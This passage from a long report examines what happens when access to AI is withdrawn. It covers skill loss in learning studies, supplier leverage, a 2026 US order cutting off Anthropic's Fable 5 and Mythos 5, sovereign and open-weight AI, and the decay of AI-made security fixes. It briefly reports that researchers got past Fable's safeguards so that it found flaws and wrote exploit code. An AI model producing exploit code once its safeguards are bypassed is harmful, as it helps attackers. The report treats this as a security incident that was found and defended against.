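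These comparisons are less reliable than the experiments they come from, because people chose how to use the AI. In Liu and colleagues' data, for example, people who had access to the AI but reported not using it solved 89% of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than people who never had access. Neither group used AI, so the difference probably reflects chance or what kind of people turn down help. The same caution applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked.

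An experiment with a better result suggests that AI explanations can add to learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it under supervision, some of them with ordinary AI tools. Access to AI raised scores on an unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile, and the gain was still there a week later. An earlier version of the study attributes part of the gain to students spending less time writing and more time looking for information. Students who used AI to explain concepts gained most, while those who used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it.

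It also seems to help if people have to do part of the work themselves. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners used OpenAI's Codex to write programs but then had to modify code by hand. Once Codex was gone, they did as well as other beginners, and a week later they did slightly better, though that difference could be chance. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed their attempts and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a very large effect.

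Fan concludes that results depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking, but regards this as unproven. Researchers have randomly assigned people to chatbots that give answers or hints, but they cannot assign how hard a person thinks. Many of the studies are also too small. Fan cites a review of 56 studies in which only 21% had enough participants to meet a minimum standard of statistical power.

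Being a novice can therefore help or hurt. New customer-service agents had the most to learn from their assistant's suggestions, and many learned it. The programmers were new only to Trio, but those without AI scored higher on average at every level of general experience. The effect seems to depend on whether a person is new to the particular task and whether the AI's help leaves them something to work out.

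### Months of use

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, but Fan cites one by Barcaui in which 120 students studied with or without unrestricted chatbot use and took a surprise test 45 days later. The chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower, so the harm can last for weeks after the lesson.

In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school pupils for 30 months. Pupils started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in scores between those who had started and those who had not. After pupils adopted AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished their homework 30% faster, but within six months their scores on closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Scores fell by 18% on high-school entrance exams and by 24% on college entrance exams, and the full loss took about two years to appear.

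About 80% of the AI users handed in very good homework after spending very little time on it, which suggests that AI was doing it for them. The losses were concentrated in this group, while pupils who used AI but spent as long on their homework as non-users lost little. The Decoder's *A 26000 student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* reports that pupils who used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5%, while those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%.

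However, these pupils chose for themselves whether to use AI. A pupil who is losing interest in school may use AI to get homework over with, and would have done worse in exams anyway. This could make AI look more harmful than it is, and could also explain why the heaviest users lost the most.

A study by Rismanchian and colleagues addresses declining interest differently, by comparing two kinds of mathematics problem. When ChatGPT appeared, chatbots could easily solve word problems but not problems that required drawing a graph. FutureEd reports that students' success on word problems in supervised tests fell from about 80% to 60% after ChatGPT's release, while their success on graphing problems did not decline. A general loss of interest in mathematics should have lowered both. The size of the fall is unclear, though, because FutureEd also describes it as a 25% reduction in the odds of a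 correct answer, which would only lower 80% to 75%.

Strong learners may be able to use AI heavily without losing skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more reliant on AI generally improved more slowly, except for those who also appeared on the rosters of major international contests. Among newer users who reached the main university contest, those whose practice had shifted most towards AI tended to perform better when they had no AI. Programmers who let AI replace their practice may never have qualified for these contests, so the results don't show that heavy use would suit most people.

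### Not learning, losing skill and trying less

People may do worse without AI because they never learned a skill, have lost one, or are trying less hard now that they expect help. Each problem needs a different remedy and takes a different length of time to fix, so an institution needs to know which has happened.

The Turkish pupils and the programmers ended up knowing less than the people they were compared with, but probably more than when they started. Their ability to work without AI had probably grown more slowly rather than shrunk.

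To show that people have lost a skill, researchers have to test them before and after. The Polish study did this, but lack of practice is an unlikely explanation for its result. The doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and after AI arrived they still did almost half of their examinations without it.

Reduced effort fits the Polish result better, if AI caused it at all. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms became worse at detecting cancer when they expected a computer to help, and another in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI. A doctor who is making less effort still has the skill and may start using it again once it is clear that no help is coming.

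Liu and colleagues' participants who lost access to AI probably tried less hard too. Adults don't forget fractions in 15 minutes, although the AI users had less chance to refresh their memory. In the second experiment, former AI users solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with about 83% for the other participants, so skipping accounts for roughly a third of the six-point gap in overall scores. Pay didn't depend on right answers, so participants lost no money by giving up. People would have more reason to persist in a real emergency.

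A withdrawal test can help distinguish these explanations if it lasts for weeks and the results matter to the people taking it. Staff who had only been trying less should recover within days. Those who have lost a skill should recover more slowly, as they practise, and those who never had the skill will probably need someone to teach them.

### Older and newer models

The experiments and field studies used AI systems from several generations.

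| Study | AI | When people worked without it | Unaided result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Reply assistant in use by 2020 | During outages | Faster after three months of use |
| *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* | Codex | Immediately and a week later | Similar |
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4 | In the same session | Lower with answers, similar with hints |
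| Shen and Tamkin | GPT-4o | Within about an hour | Lower |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5 | Immediately | Lower |

The most favourable results come from the two oldest systems, but the tasks differed as much as the models. The customer-service assistant made suggestions that agents often rejected, whereas GPT-5 would give a finished answer to anyone who asked.

Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the correct solutions, so its users did not learn wrong methods from it, but they still did worse afterwards. So GPT-4's mistakes are unlikely to explain all of the harm in Turkey. A more accurate model may increase the harm to people who only want answers, because they have less reason to check its work. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which carry out whole tasks with little human involvement, to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a better AI leads more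 people to delegate until they lose their skill.

A stronger model could also be a better teacher. The researchers in Turkey had to supply the solutions for their hint-giving chatbot, but newer models can solve school mathematics reliably and could give accurate hints on problems that no teacher has prepared. Pupils might still not learn more than they do from a textbook, since the Turkish pupils with hints did not. To find out, researchers would need to have similar pupils study the same lesson with either an older or a newer model, under the same rules about hints and answers, and test them without AI some weeks later.

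## Who can cut off access to AI, and what a country can own

In the experiments on learning, researchers decided when to take the AI away. Outside the laboratory, a developer can close an account, a cloud company can stop renting out its machines, and a government can order either to do so. This gives them leverage, the power that comes from being able to withdraw help or change its terms. They can use leverage without cutting anyone off, because users who fear losing access may accept a higher price or a political demand.

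### Where leverage comes from

Albert Hirschman studied this kind of power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of bottlenecks in the AI supply chain, credits him with the idea that a large country can draw smaller ones into trade and then exploit their dependence. Germany did this in the 1930s by buying much of what south-eastern Europe exported. The trade mattered far more to the smaller countries than to Germany, so they had good reason to fear losing it.

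The American sociologist Richard Emerson put more weight on alternatives. His paper *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) proposed that A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants what B provides, and falls with how easily A can get it elsewhere. B's power over A equals that dependence. This power belongs to a relationship, so a company may have great power over one customer and almost none over another. B has this potential power even if it never makes a demand, but an outsider sees it at work only when B asks for something A would rather refuse.

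Emerson counted the cost of an alternative as part of dependence. For AI, much of that cost comes from switching, which includes rewriting software, testing the new model and retraining staff.

An example shows how these costs affect leverage. Suppose a rented AI system brings a health service benefits worth 100 a year and costs 30, for a net gain of 70. Without any AI, the gain would be 20. Losing the system would therefore leave the health service 50 worse off, and the supplier could demand almost that much on top of the price before the health service would do better to refuse. Now suppose a second supplier offers a system with a net gain of 60, and switching to it costs 15.

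| Situation | Best the health service can do in the first year without its supplier | Cost of losing the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 20 | 50 |
| Two suppliers, switching costs 15 | 45 | 25 |
| Two suppliers, switch already prepared | 60 | 10 |
| Two suppliers, one government can stop both | 20 | 50 |

The second supplier halves the first one's leverage even if the health service never buys anything from it. Preparing the switch in advance reduces the leverage further but also costs money. If both companies have to obey the same government, the second supplier gives no protection against that government.

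The supplier also loses its profit on the contract if it carries out its threat. If that profit is 20, the supplier gives up 20 to inflict a loss of 50 when the customer has no other supplier, but a loss of only 10 when the customer is ready to switch, which makes the threat much less believable.

A supplier can gain information as well as concessions. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman pointed out in 2019 that a state that controls a network's hub can both watch what passes through it and deny access to it. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. A foreign agency that uses the model to look for flaws in its own systems may be leaving a record of those flaws with a company subject to US law.

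### What it costs to insure separately

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant country, or "hegemon", that threatens to withhold inputs from the rest of the world. A foreign firm or government can accept the hegemon's demands and keep access, or refuse and lose it. The harm from losing access limits how much the hegemon can demand. The hegemon can increase that harm by improving its own product or by making the alternatives worse, for example by insisting that customers use less of a domestic product.

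Other countries can narrow the gap by supporting alternatives at home, but this sacrifices value when a product improves as more people use it. Suppose ten countries share an AI service that is worth 20 plus 5 for every country using it, so each gains 70. A domestic system would be worth 40 to a country, but only if its own hospitals and offices used it instead of the shared one. If the hegemon takes everything above what a country would have without AI, each country keeps only 20 and is better off leaving. Each departure makes the shared service worth 5 less to every country that remains. Once all ten have left, each gets 40 instead of the 70 it would have had without coercion.

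The hegemon also loses its customers. In this example, if it could commit to taking no more than 15 from each country, the countries would stay and keep 55 each, and the hegemon would collect 150 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues find the same general result in their model, where a hegemon can gain from rules that bind only itself because they give other countries less reason to build alternatives. But it is hard to make the commitment believable, since the hegemon will again be tempted to use its leverage once everyone has joined.

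They also find that leverage grows very steeply as a supplier approaches complete control. With the kind of production function they use, losing a supplier that has a share s of the market multiplies the cost of the input by

(1 − s)^(−1/(e − 1)),

where e measures how easily buyers can substitute one supplier's product for another's. If e is 3, the cost rises 4.5 times when the lost supplier had 95% of the market, but only 2.6 times when it had 85%. Going from 60% to 50% makes little difference, lowering the multiple from 1.6 to 1.4. A country that depends almost entirely on one source can therefore gain a lot of security by moving a tenth of its purchases elsewhere.

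The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can serve everyone at their old prices, but AI companies that are short of chips may be unable to do that in a crisis. Clayton and colleagues did not estimate leverage from AI. They attribute American economic power largely to financial services and nearly all of China's to manufacturing.

### The access cut of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for cyber defence. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad,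 including the company's foreign employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. LBC reported that Amazon's cloud business cut off "all users in all regions". Anthropic's other models kept working.

The order came in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters) that Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. He required a licence for any export and threatened criminal and civil penalties. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies.

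The alarm had started when Amazon researchers got round Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the tests and found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

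Accounts conflict about what happened before the release. An administration official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to delay the models. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and had approved its release.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted listed "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, but Fable remained unavailable. On 30 June, after 18 days, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The company was still working with the government to extend Mythos to the rest of its intended partners, including foreign ones.

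Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the meantime the company trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the US government expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and a large allocation of computing power. Some of these commitments continued earlier cooperation, so the order may not have prompted all of them. Foreign customers had no part in these arrangements, although the stricter filter applied to them too.

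The legal basis for the order was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend controls to remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. A Harvard Law Review essay adds that one of the rules Lutnick relied on concerns a defined set of countries, yet the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

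### Kill switch or clumsy response

Many Europeans took the episode as proof that Washington has a "kill switch" for the AI they use. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, Reiners (2026) thinks they overreacted. In his view, officials responded hastily to a security scare with the only tool they had, and a government that wanted to coerce its allies could find ways that didn't damage its own most profitable companies.

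Much of the evidence supports his account of the motive. Nobody has reported that the United States demanded anything from a foreign government in return for access. Americans lost access to the models too, and the officials negotiated with Anthropic over safeguards. S&P Global (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued the order without a review by other agencies, which looks more like haste than a planned use of economic power.

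But the fact that the order was a mistake doesn't help a hospital that loses access to a model. Emerson distinguishes between having power and using it. The episode was strong evidence that the United States could cut off its allies within hours and without warning, but weak evidence that it wanted to coerce them. The order made no exception for Britain, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the release.

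The cut was also a mild test of foreign users' dependence on American AI. Fable and Mythos had been available for only three days, so few organisations could have rebuilt their work around them, and customers could go back to older Anthropic models. An order covering every American model would do far more harm, but it is hard to estimate how much from the June episode.

The next cutoff might be easier to target. In June the government could not stop foreigners from using the models without Anthropic also cutting off Americans, so the order harmed Americans too and gave influential companies a reason to oppose it. If developers learn to verify nationality, or sell their best models only to approved customers, a government could exclude one country with little harm to its own. On the day Lutnick exempted the trusted partners, another American developer announced that it was releasing its new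 models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and had shared their names with officials. It described this as a short-term step. Such lists may be a sensible way to keep dangerous capabilities from attackers, but they also make it easier to withdraw access selectively.

### The Pentagon's fear of its supplier

The US government has itself worried about depending on Anthropic. In July 2025 the company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and became the only provider of AI models on the government's classified networks, according to Index.vn's *Federal appeals court in Washington DC denies Anthropic request*. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

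The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California blocked one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

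The fear is reasonable in principle. A supplier that disapproves of a military operation might refuse to support it or change how a later version of the model behaves, and a military with only one supplier would have little time to respond. Foreign governments have the same concern about American companies. The Pentagon could have addressed its concern by adding a second supplier, but the designation went further and barred defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, which fits the California court's view that the government was punishing Anthropic.

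The Pentagon is also in a much stronger position than most customers. Several of Anthropic's leading competitors are American, and the US government has legal power over all of them. In June the government was treating Anthropic's models as too risky for its own military while stopping foreigners from using them. A foreign ministry in a dispute with the same company would have had no such legal power and fewer alternatives at home.

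### What ownership secures

Governments have responded with "sovereign AI", an effort to own or control some or all of the chips, data centres, models and skills they need to use AI. This has become a large market. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts Nvidia's revenue from sovereign AI at about $30 billion, or 14% of its total. It also found that Nvidia supports "AI factories", ready-made data centres for AI, in 25 countries, and that OpenAI runs 18 national partnerships.

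Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI increase local control, but often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on those companies. Most of the smaller companies that sell sovereign AI also build on foreign technology. Because the study draws on public information about these companies' main programmes, it is better evidence of what they offer than of what a customer could do alone. Finding out what a customer could do alone would require a withdrawal test, and the result would depend on which parts of the system the country owned.

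**Chips.** A country that owns its chips can keep using them after the seller's government bans further sales, but it has to replace chips that fail and add more as demand grows. US export controls held up the Nvidia chips for Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, which badly delayed the project. Changing supplier is slow because moving from Nvidia to a competitor such as AMD can mean rewriting a lot of code. Nvidia's main competitors are also American. France's SiPearl and Japan's Rapidus are trying to provide domestic chips, but few countries have similar companies.

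**Data centres.** Local data centres keep records inside the country and can give local developers computing power they previously struggled to get. How well they protect against a foreign order depends on who runs them and who owns the technology. Meinhardt and colleagues describe several arrangements for cloud computing.

| Arrangement | Who runs it | What the customer gains | What could still go wrong |
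|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud with local controls | The American company | Data stays in the country, and the customer may hold the encryption keys | The company has to obey US orders |
| Local operator using American technology | A domestic or jointly owned firm | Better legal protection from foreign demands for data | The American company could stop providing updates and support |
| Disconnected cloud | Approved local staff | It can keep running without an outside connection | Equipment and software still come from abroad |

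Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight any order to suspend their European services in court. A court case could buy customers time, but by making the promise, the companies also concede that the US government might give such an order. Even disconnected systems may not be as separate as they look. Meinhardt and colleagues cite concerns that many European defence agencies remain exposed because their systems are so closely integrated with those of American companies.

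**Models.** OpenAI offers governments versions of its models adapted to local languages and needs, sometimes running in a local data centre. Governments cannot inspect or retrain the underlying model themselves. If OpenAI withdrew, a ministry might keep the data centre but need another model to run in it. OpenAI has shelved a large data centre project in Britain, which shows that commercial decisions can disrupt national plans, just as political ones can.

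**Data.** *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) explains that early ideas of digital sovereignty mostly concerned the control of data crossing borders. Keeping hospital records in the country protects patients' privacy, but a hospital that loses access to a diagnostic model can't replace it with the records alone. Data may be more useful in bargaining. Iceland, for example, provided language data to OpenAI as part of a partnership to preserve Icelandic. Once a developer has a copy, though, the country has less to offer unless it keeps producing data the developer wants.

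**Skills.** Skilled staff can find a replacement for any of the other layers, if one exists. In China's steel industry, the plants whose workers had Soviet training were the ones that later replaced their Soviet machines. Nvidia also trains local engineers, but on its own products. An engineer who knows only one company's tools can keep a data centre running, but may not be able to move it to another supplier. A government could require training partners to teach staff to run the same service on a competitor's system, and then ask the staff to do so once a year.

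Buying more parts of its AI system from the same company can make a customer easier to cut off. Nvidia now sells data centre designs, software and models as well as chips, and a government that buys all of these has more to replace if the relationship ends. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) points out that under the American programme to export "sovereign" AI, partner countries decide how to configure and govern the systems, while advanced chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure remain American or under American control.

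### What open-weight models secure

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Neither the developer nor its home government can switch off a copy that another government has already downloaded. Users can also adapt the model to a local language and run it without sending confidential documents abroad.

A downloaded model can make a large difference in a withdrawal test. The agency in the earlier example needed to clear 50 security cases a week, but its staff could clear only 25 without AI. If a downloaded model on the agency's own machines lets them clear 80, the agency may still prefer a rented frontier model that brings the total to 120, but it no longer depends on the rented model. Losing it would reduce the total from 120 to 80, still well above the 50 the agency needs.

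The June episode suggests that such substitutes are realistic for some security work. When Anthropic repeated Amazon's tests, Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable and produced the same demonstration of how to exploit one. Kimi is among the Chinese open-weight models that Reiners expects Europeans to find hard to resist, because they perform about as well as American ones and cost much less to run. But the tests covered only a few relatively simple flaws. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so a defender who needed that level of skill would have lost some capability by switching to Kimi.

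A downloaded model still needs computers to run on. If a ministry runs a Chinese model on an American cloud, the cloud company can still cut it off, and the ministry has only changed which foreign company can do so. Running the model domestically takes chips, electricity and engineers. A ministry that owns enough machines for an average day but rents more when demand peaks would have to decide in advance which services to stop if it lost the rented ones.

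The developer can also stop publishing new versions or start charging for them. The old copy would keep working but gradually fall behind, and its owner would have to fix any security problems without the developer's help. Chinese models carry a further risk for Europe, which has been trying to reduce its use of Chinese technology for security reasons. Engineers who have the weights can test a model as often as they like, but nobody can yet rule out hidden faults by inspecting its billions of parameters.

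Having a model does not give a country the ability to train its successor. The weights do not include the training data, the record of failed experiments, or the judgement of the people who ran the training. In this respect, they resemble the Soviet blast furnaces that arrived in China without instructors. A country's engineers may learn far more from adapting an open model than from renting one. But adapting a model takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train a frontier model, so the country may still lack the computers to train the next model even if it has the engineers.

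### How far China has replaced foreign chips

China has gone further than any other country in trying to replace American AI chips, partly because the United States began restricting sales of the most advanced ones to China in October 2022. Three years later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Chinese regulators contributed to the fall by discouraging companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that were still available to them. Clayton and colleagues would call this an anti-coercion policy, since it gives up some of the gains from trade to build a domestic alternative.

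But Nvidia's share of sales does not show how much of the computing power from its chips Chinese suppliers have replaced. Suppose Chinese companies need 100 units of computing power a year and used to buy 95 from Nvidia. If Nvidia's sales stop and domestic firms can make only 40, the domestic share of sales rises to 100%, but the country meets 40% of its need.

By late 2025 China's chip industry could make useful AI chips, but it could not match the best foreign ones or produce nearly enough of its own. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, cannot use the most advanced foreign factories. Its main manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on a chip and come only from the Dutch company ASML. SMIC can make fairly advanced chips with older machines, but this takes more steps and wastes more chips. The supply of the fast memory that AI chips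 need has been another bottleneck. Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system, launched in 2025, links 384 chips, compared with 72 in a comparable Nvidia system, and uses several times as much electricity.

China's success with AI models can make its chip industry look more independent than it is. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained V3, the model that made it famous, on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American export controls. Brause and Mulani's *Visions of Sovereign AI* rates only the United States and China as fully sovereign in AI. That rating may be fair if sovereignty means being able to keep current services running through an embargo, but it is too generous to China if sovereignty means being able to train the next generation of models without foreign chips.

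Nvidia also keeps improving, as foreign computer makers did while Brazil protected its own. But the controls gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have struggled to win, just as Napoleon's blockade gave work to French spinners. In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, reasoning that restricting supply would hand the market to Huawei. If China's chip industry keeps improving, the United States will lose some of this leverage whether or not it uses it, though using it probably speeds up the loss.

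### Negotiating access, building at home or pooling

Few other countries have China's engineers, its huge domestic market or its government's willingness to pay. Emerson listed four ways for the weaker side to reduce a power imbalance: want the product less, find another source, become more valuable to the stronger side, or join with others so that the stronger side has fewer alternatives. The first is hard to recommend to a government that expects AI to improve its hospitals and defences, but the other three correspond to the main positions in the debate on sovereign AI.

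Those who favour negotiation want the United States to guarantee access. Reiners argues that this would serve American interests too, because allies who trusted the supply would have less reason to look elsewhere. In Clayton and colleagues' model, a dominant country has the same reason to limit its own coercion. So far the Europeans have had little success. When the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, in June 2026, its senior digital official asked for guaranteed access to advanced chips and models but did not get it. France had dropped its objections to joining after informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American chip export controls, for instance on ASML's machines.

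ASML gives Europe something to bargain with, since the world's most advanced chips depend on its machines. But withholding the machines would also hurt Europe, which needs those chips, and ASML relies on American components. An American guarantee of access to AI would be most useful if the United States would lose something definite by breaking it, such as access to a European product. Without such a penalty, a future commerce secretary frightened by a security report might ignore the guarantee.

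Supporters of building at home answer that a country cannot lose what it runs itself. The argument is strongest for services that must not stop, such as emergency communications, and for capabilities that don't have to match the frontier. It is much weaker for frontier models. Meinhardt and colleagues regard complete self-sufficiency as practically impossible, and Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) warns that sovereign AI can lead to protectionism, incompatible standards and duplicated or wasted public investment. A government could easily spend its budget on a national model that civil servants avoid because a foreign one works better. Civil servants then won't know how to work with the national model when they need to, and its engineers will get little practice improving it.

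A fallback can be much cheaper than full replacement. If a supplier has 95% of a country's market, a modest domestic capacity that people use regularly will remove much of the supplier's leverage. This favours spending on an open-weight model, enough machines for essential services and the staff to run them, while renting frontier models for everything else. It also favours writing software that works with several models. The right amount of fallback capacity depends on the service, since an air defence network, unlike a tax office, cannot wait a month for a new system.

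Middle powers, countries with substantial resources but no frontier AI industry, could also share the cost of a fallback data centre. Suppose the data centre and the team to run it cost 100 a year, and each of ten countries stands to lose 50 if its access ends. None would build it alone, but each would pay only 10 if they split the cost, which may be good value. Brookings recommends alliances of this kind under the name "managed interdependence", and Reiners reports that the EU and Canada have been looking for ways to strengthen their joint bargaining position and explore alternatives to American AI.

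Pooling creates dependence on the other members. If all ten countries lose access at once, the country hosting the machines could keep them for itself, so the members would need to agree beforehand how much each gets and place the machines in more than one country. They would also need to check whose technology the pool depends on. For example, Latam-GPT relied on Amazon's cloud, so an American order could have stopped work on it in every country involved.

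## Which gains from AI last after it is withdrawn

Cutting off access to AI stops new work but does not undo finished work. A flaw that a security team repaired with a model's help stays repaired. A checked proof, a rewritten program, a stockpile of medicine and a trained employee also remain. But ongoing services that depend on AI end when access does. A hospital that uses AI to watch its network for intruders, sort incoming patients and forecast demand for beds loses all three immediately.

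Lasting results can make an institution more independent by reducing how much work it has to do, even if its staff learn nothing. The agency in the earlier example needed to clear 50 security cases a week but could clear only 25 without AI. If AI helped it rewrite its software so that half as many flaws appeared, it would need to clear only 25 a week, which its staff could do alone.

### The arithmetic of decay

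Few results last forever. Let S be the amount of protection an institution has, in any convenient unit. If it loses a share d of that protection each month and new work adds b, the next month's protection is

S′ = (1 − d)S + b.

With no new work, 54% of the protection remains after a year if d is 5%, but only 7% if d is 20%. Keeping S constant takes new work of dS every month. If b stays the same, protection eventually settles at b/d, whatever its starting level.

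After the AI is withdrawn, b usually falls to what the staff can add on their own. In the table, protection is at 100 on the day the AI stops, and the staff can add 2 a month.

| Monthly loss (d) | Monthly work needed to stay at 100 | After a year with no new work | After a year if staff add 2 a month | Level where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 89 | 111 | 200 |
| 5% | 5 | 54 | 72 | 40 |
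| 20% | 20 | 7 | 16 | 10 |

The staff can improve on what the AI left them if the loss is 1% a month, but if it is 20% a month, they lose nearly everything even though they do the same work.

Slow decay also gives an institution time to find another partner. Suppose an institution needs protection of at least 50 and would take six months to replace its AI supplier. With no new work during those months, its protection would fall to 74 at d = 5% and to 26 at d = 20%. By the definition used here, it is independent of the supplier in the first case and dependent in the second.

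The formula assumes that protection declines steadily, but some protection fails all at once. A batch of medicine may have a single expiry date, and an encryption method can work perfectly until somebody breaks it.

### What sets the rate of loss

The most important influence on d is whether the threat adapts. A flood wall weakens as its concrete cracks and the ground under it settles, but the river does not adapt to the wall. If the wall loses 1% of its protection a year, it still has about 90% after ten years. Heavier rain or new construction upstream can make it inadequate sooner, though engineers can usually predict this.

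People who attack a computer network search for its weakest point, and if the defenders close one route, the attackers try others. Each repair may last as long as the software does, but it protects the network less as attackers find other routes. Vaccines also differ in how long they stay effective. The measles vaccine has worked for decades because the virus has changed little in the ways that matter, whereas manufacturers have to update flu vaccines regularly.

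Protection also fades when the thing being protected changes. A company that updates its software every week adds new flaws along with the new code. Even old code that looks clean may contain flaws that the last tool missed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. An attacker with the newer model could presumably have found many of the 271 too, so d can rise sharply when attackers get better tools.

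To estimate d, which cannot be calculated from the number of flaws repaired, an organisation could hire testers to attack a copy of its network every few months, with the same budget each time and no repairs in between. If the share of attacks that failed fell from 80% to 62% in three months, d would be about 8% a month. The testers would have to use the best tools available to attackers at the time, or the estimate would be too low.

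### Repairing software flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations for defensive work, and also used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model flagged 6,202 possible flaws that it rated high or critical. People, mostly at six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated.

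Once a flaw is confirmed, someone has to report it to the project's maintainers, who design, test and release a repair. This took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

The table compares Anthropic's figures for serious flaws with two other sets of figures. Openwall (2026) quotes the first set, which covers all flaws, from Anthropic's dashboard. The second is Trail of Bits' *Issues found*, a public tally for 70 codebases. The last two rows cover organisations that repaired their own code.

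| Code | Flaws reported | Flaws fixed | Who made or accepted the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source, serious flaws, to 22 May | 530 | 75 | Maintainers |
| Open source, all flaws, to 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | Maintainers |
| Trail of Bits' 70 codebases, by August | 2,036 | 466 | Maintainers |
| Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 | Mozilla |
| Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security, first three weeks | Not given | Over 2,100 | Mostly companies fixing their own code |

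The May figures make progress look slower than it was. Software developers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and much of that period remained. Anthropic may also have missed maintainers' unannounced fixes. Trail of Bits' total includes reports that turned out not to need a fix, so the two sets of figures do not show a trend.

By 22 May, the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to fixing them. If Mythos had disappeared that day, maintainers would still have had 455 serious flaws to repair from the reports they had received, and Anthropic had another 827 confirmed ones ready to send. Losing the model would therefore have had little immediate effect on the number of repairs. The maintainers could also check, change or replace every repair they had made, because each was ordinary code in a project they already understood.

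Claude Security's customers may be in a weaker position, since the tool can draft repairs as well as find flaws. Whether their staff could write similar repairs without it depends on how carefully they studied the drafts.

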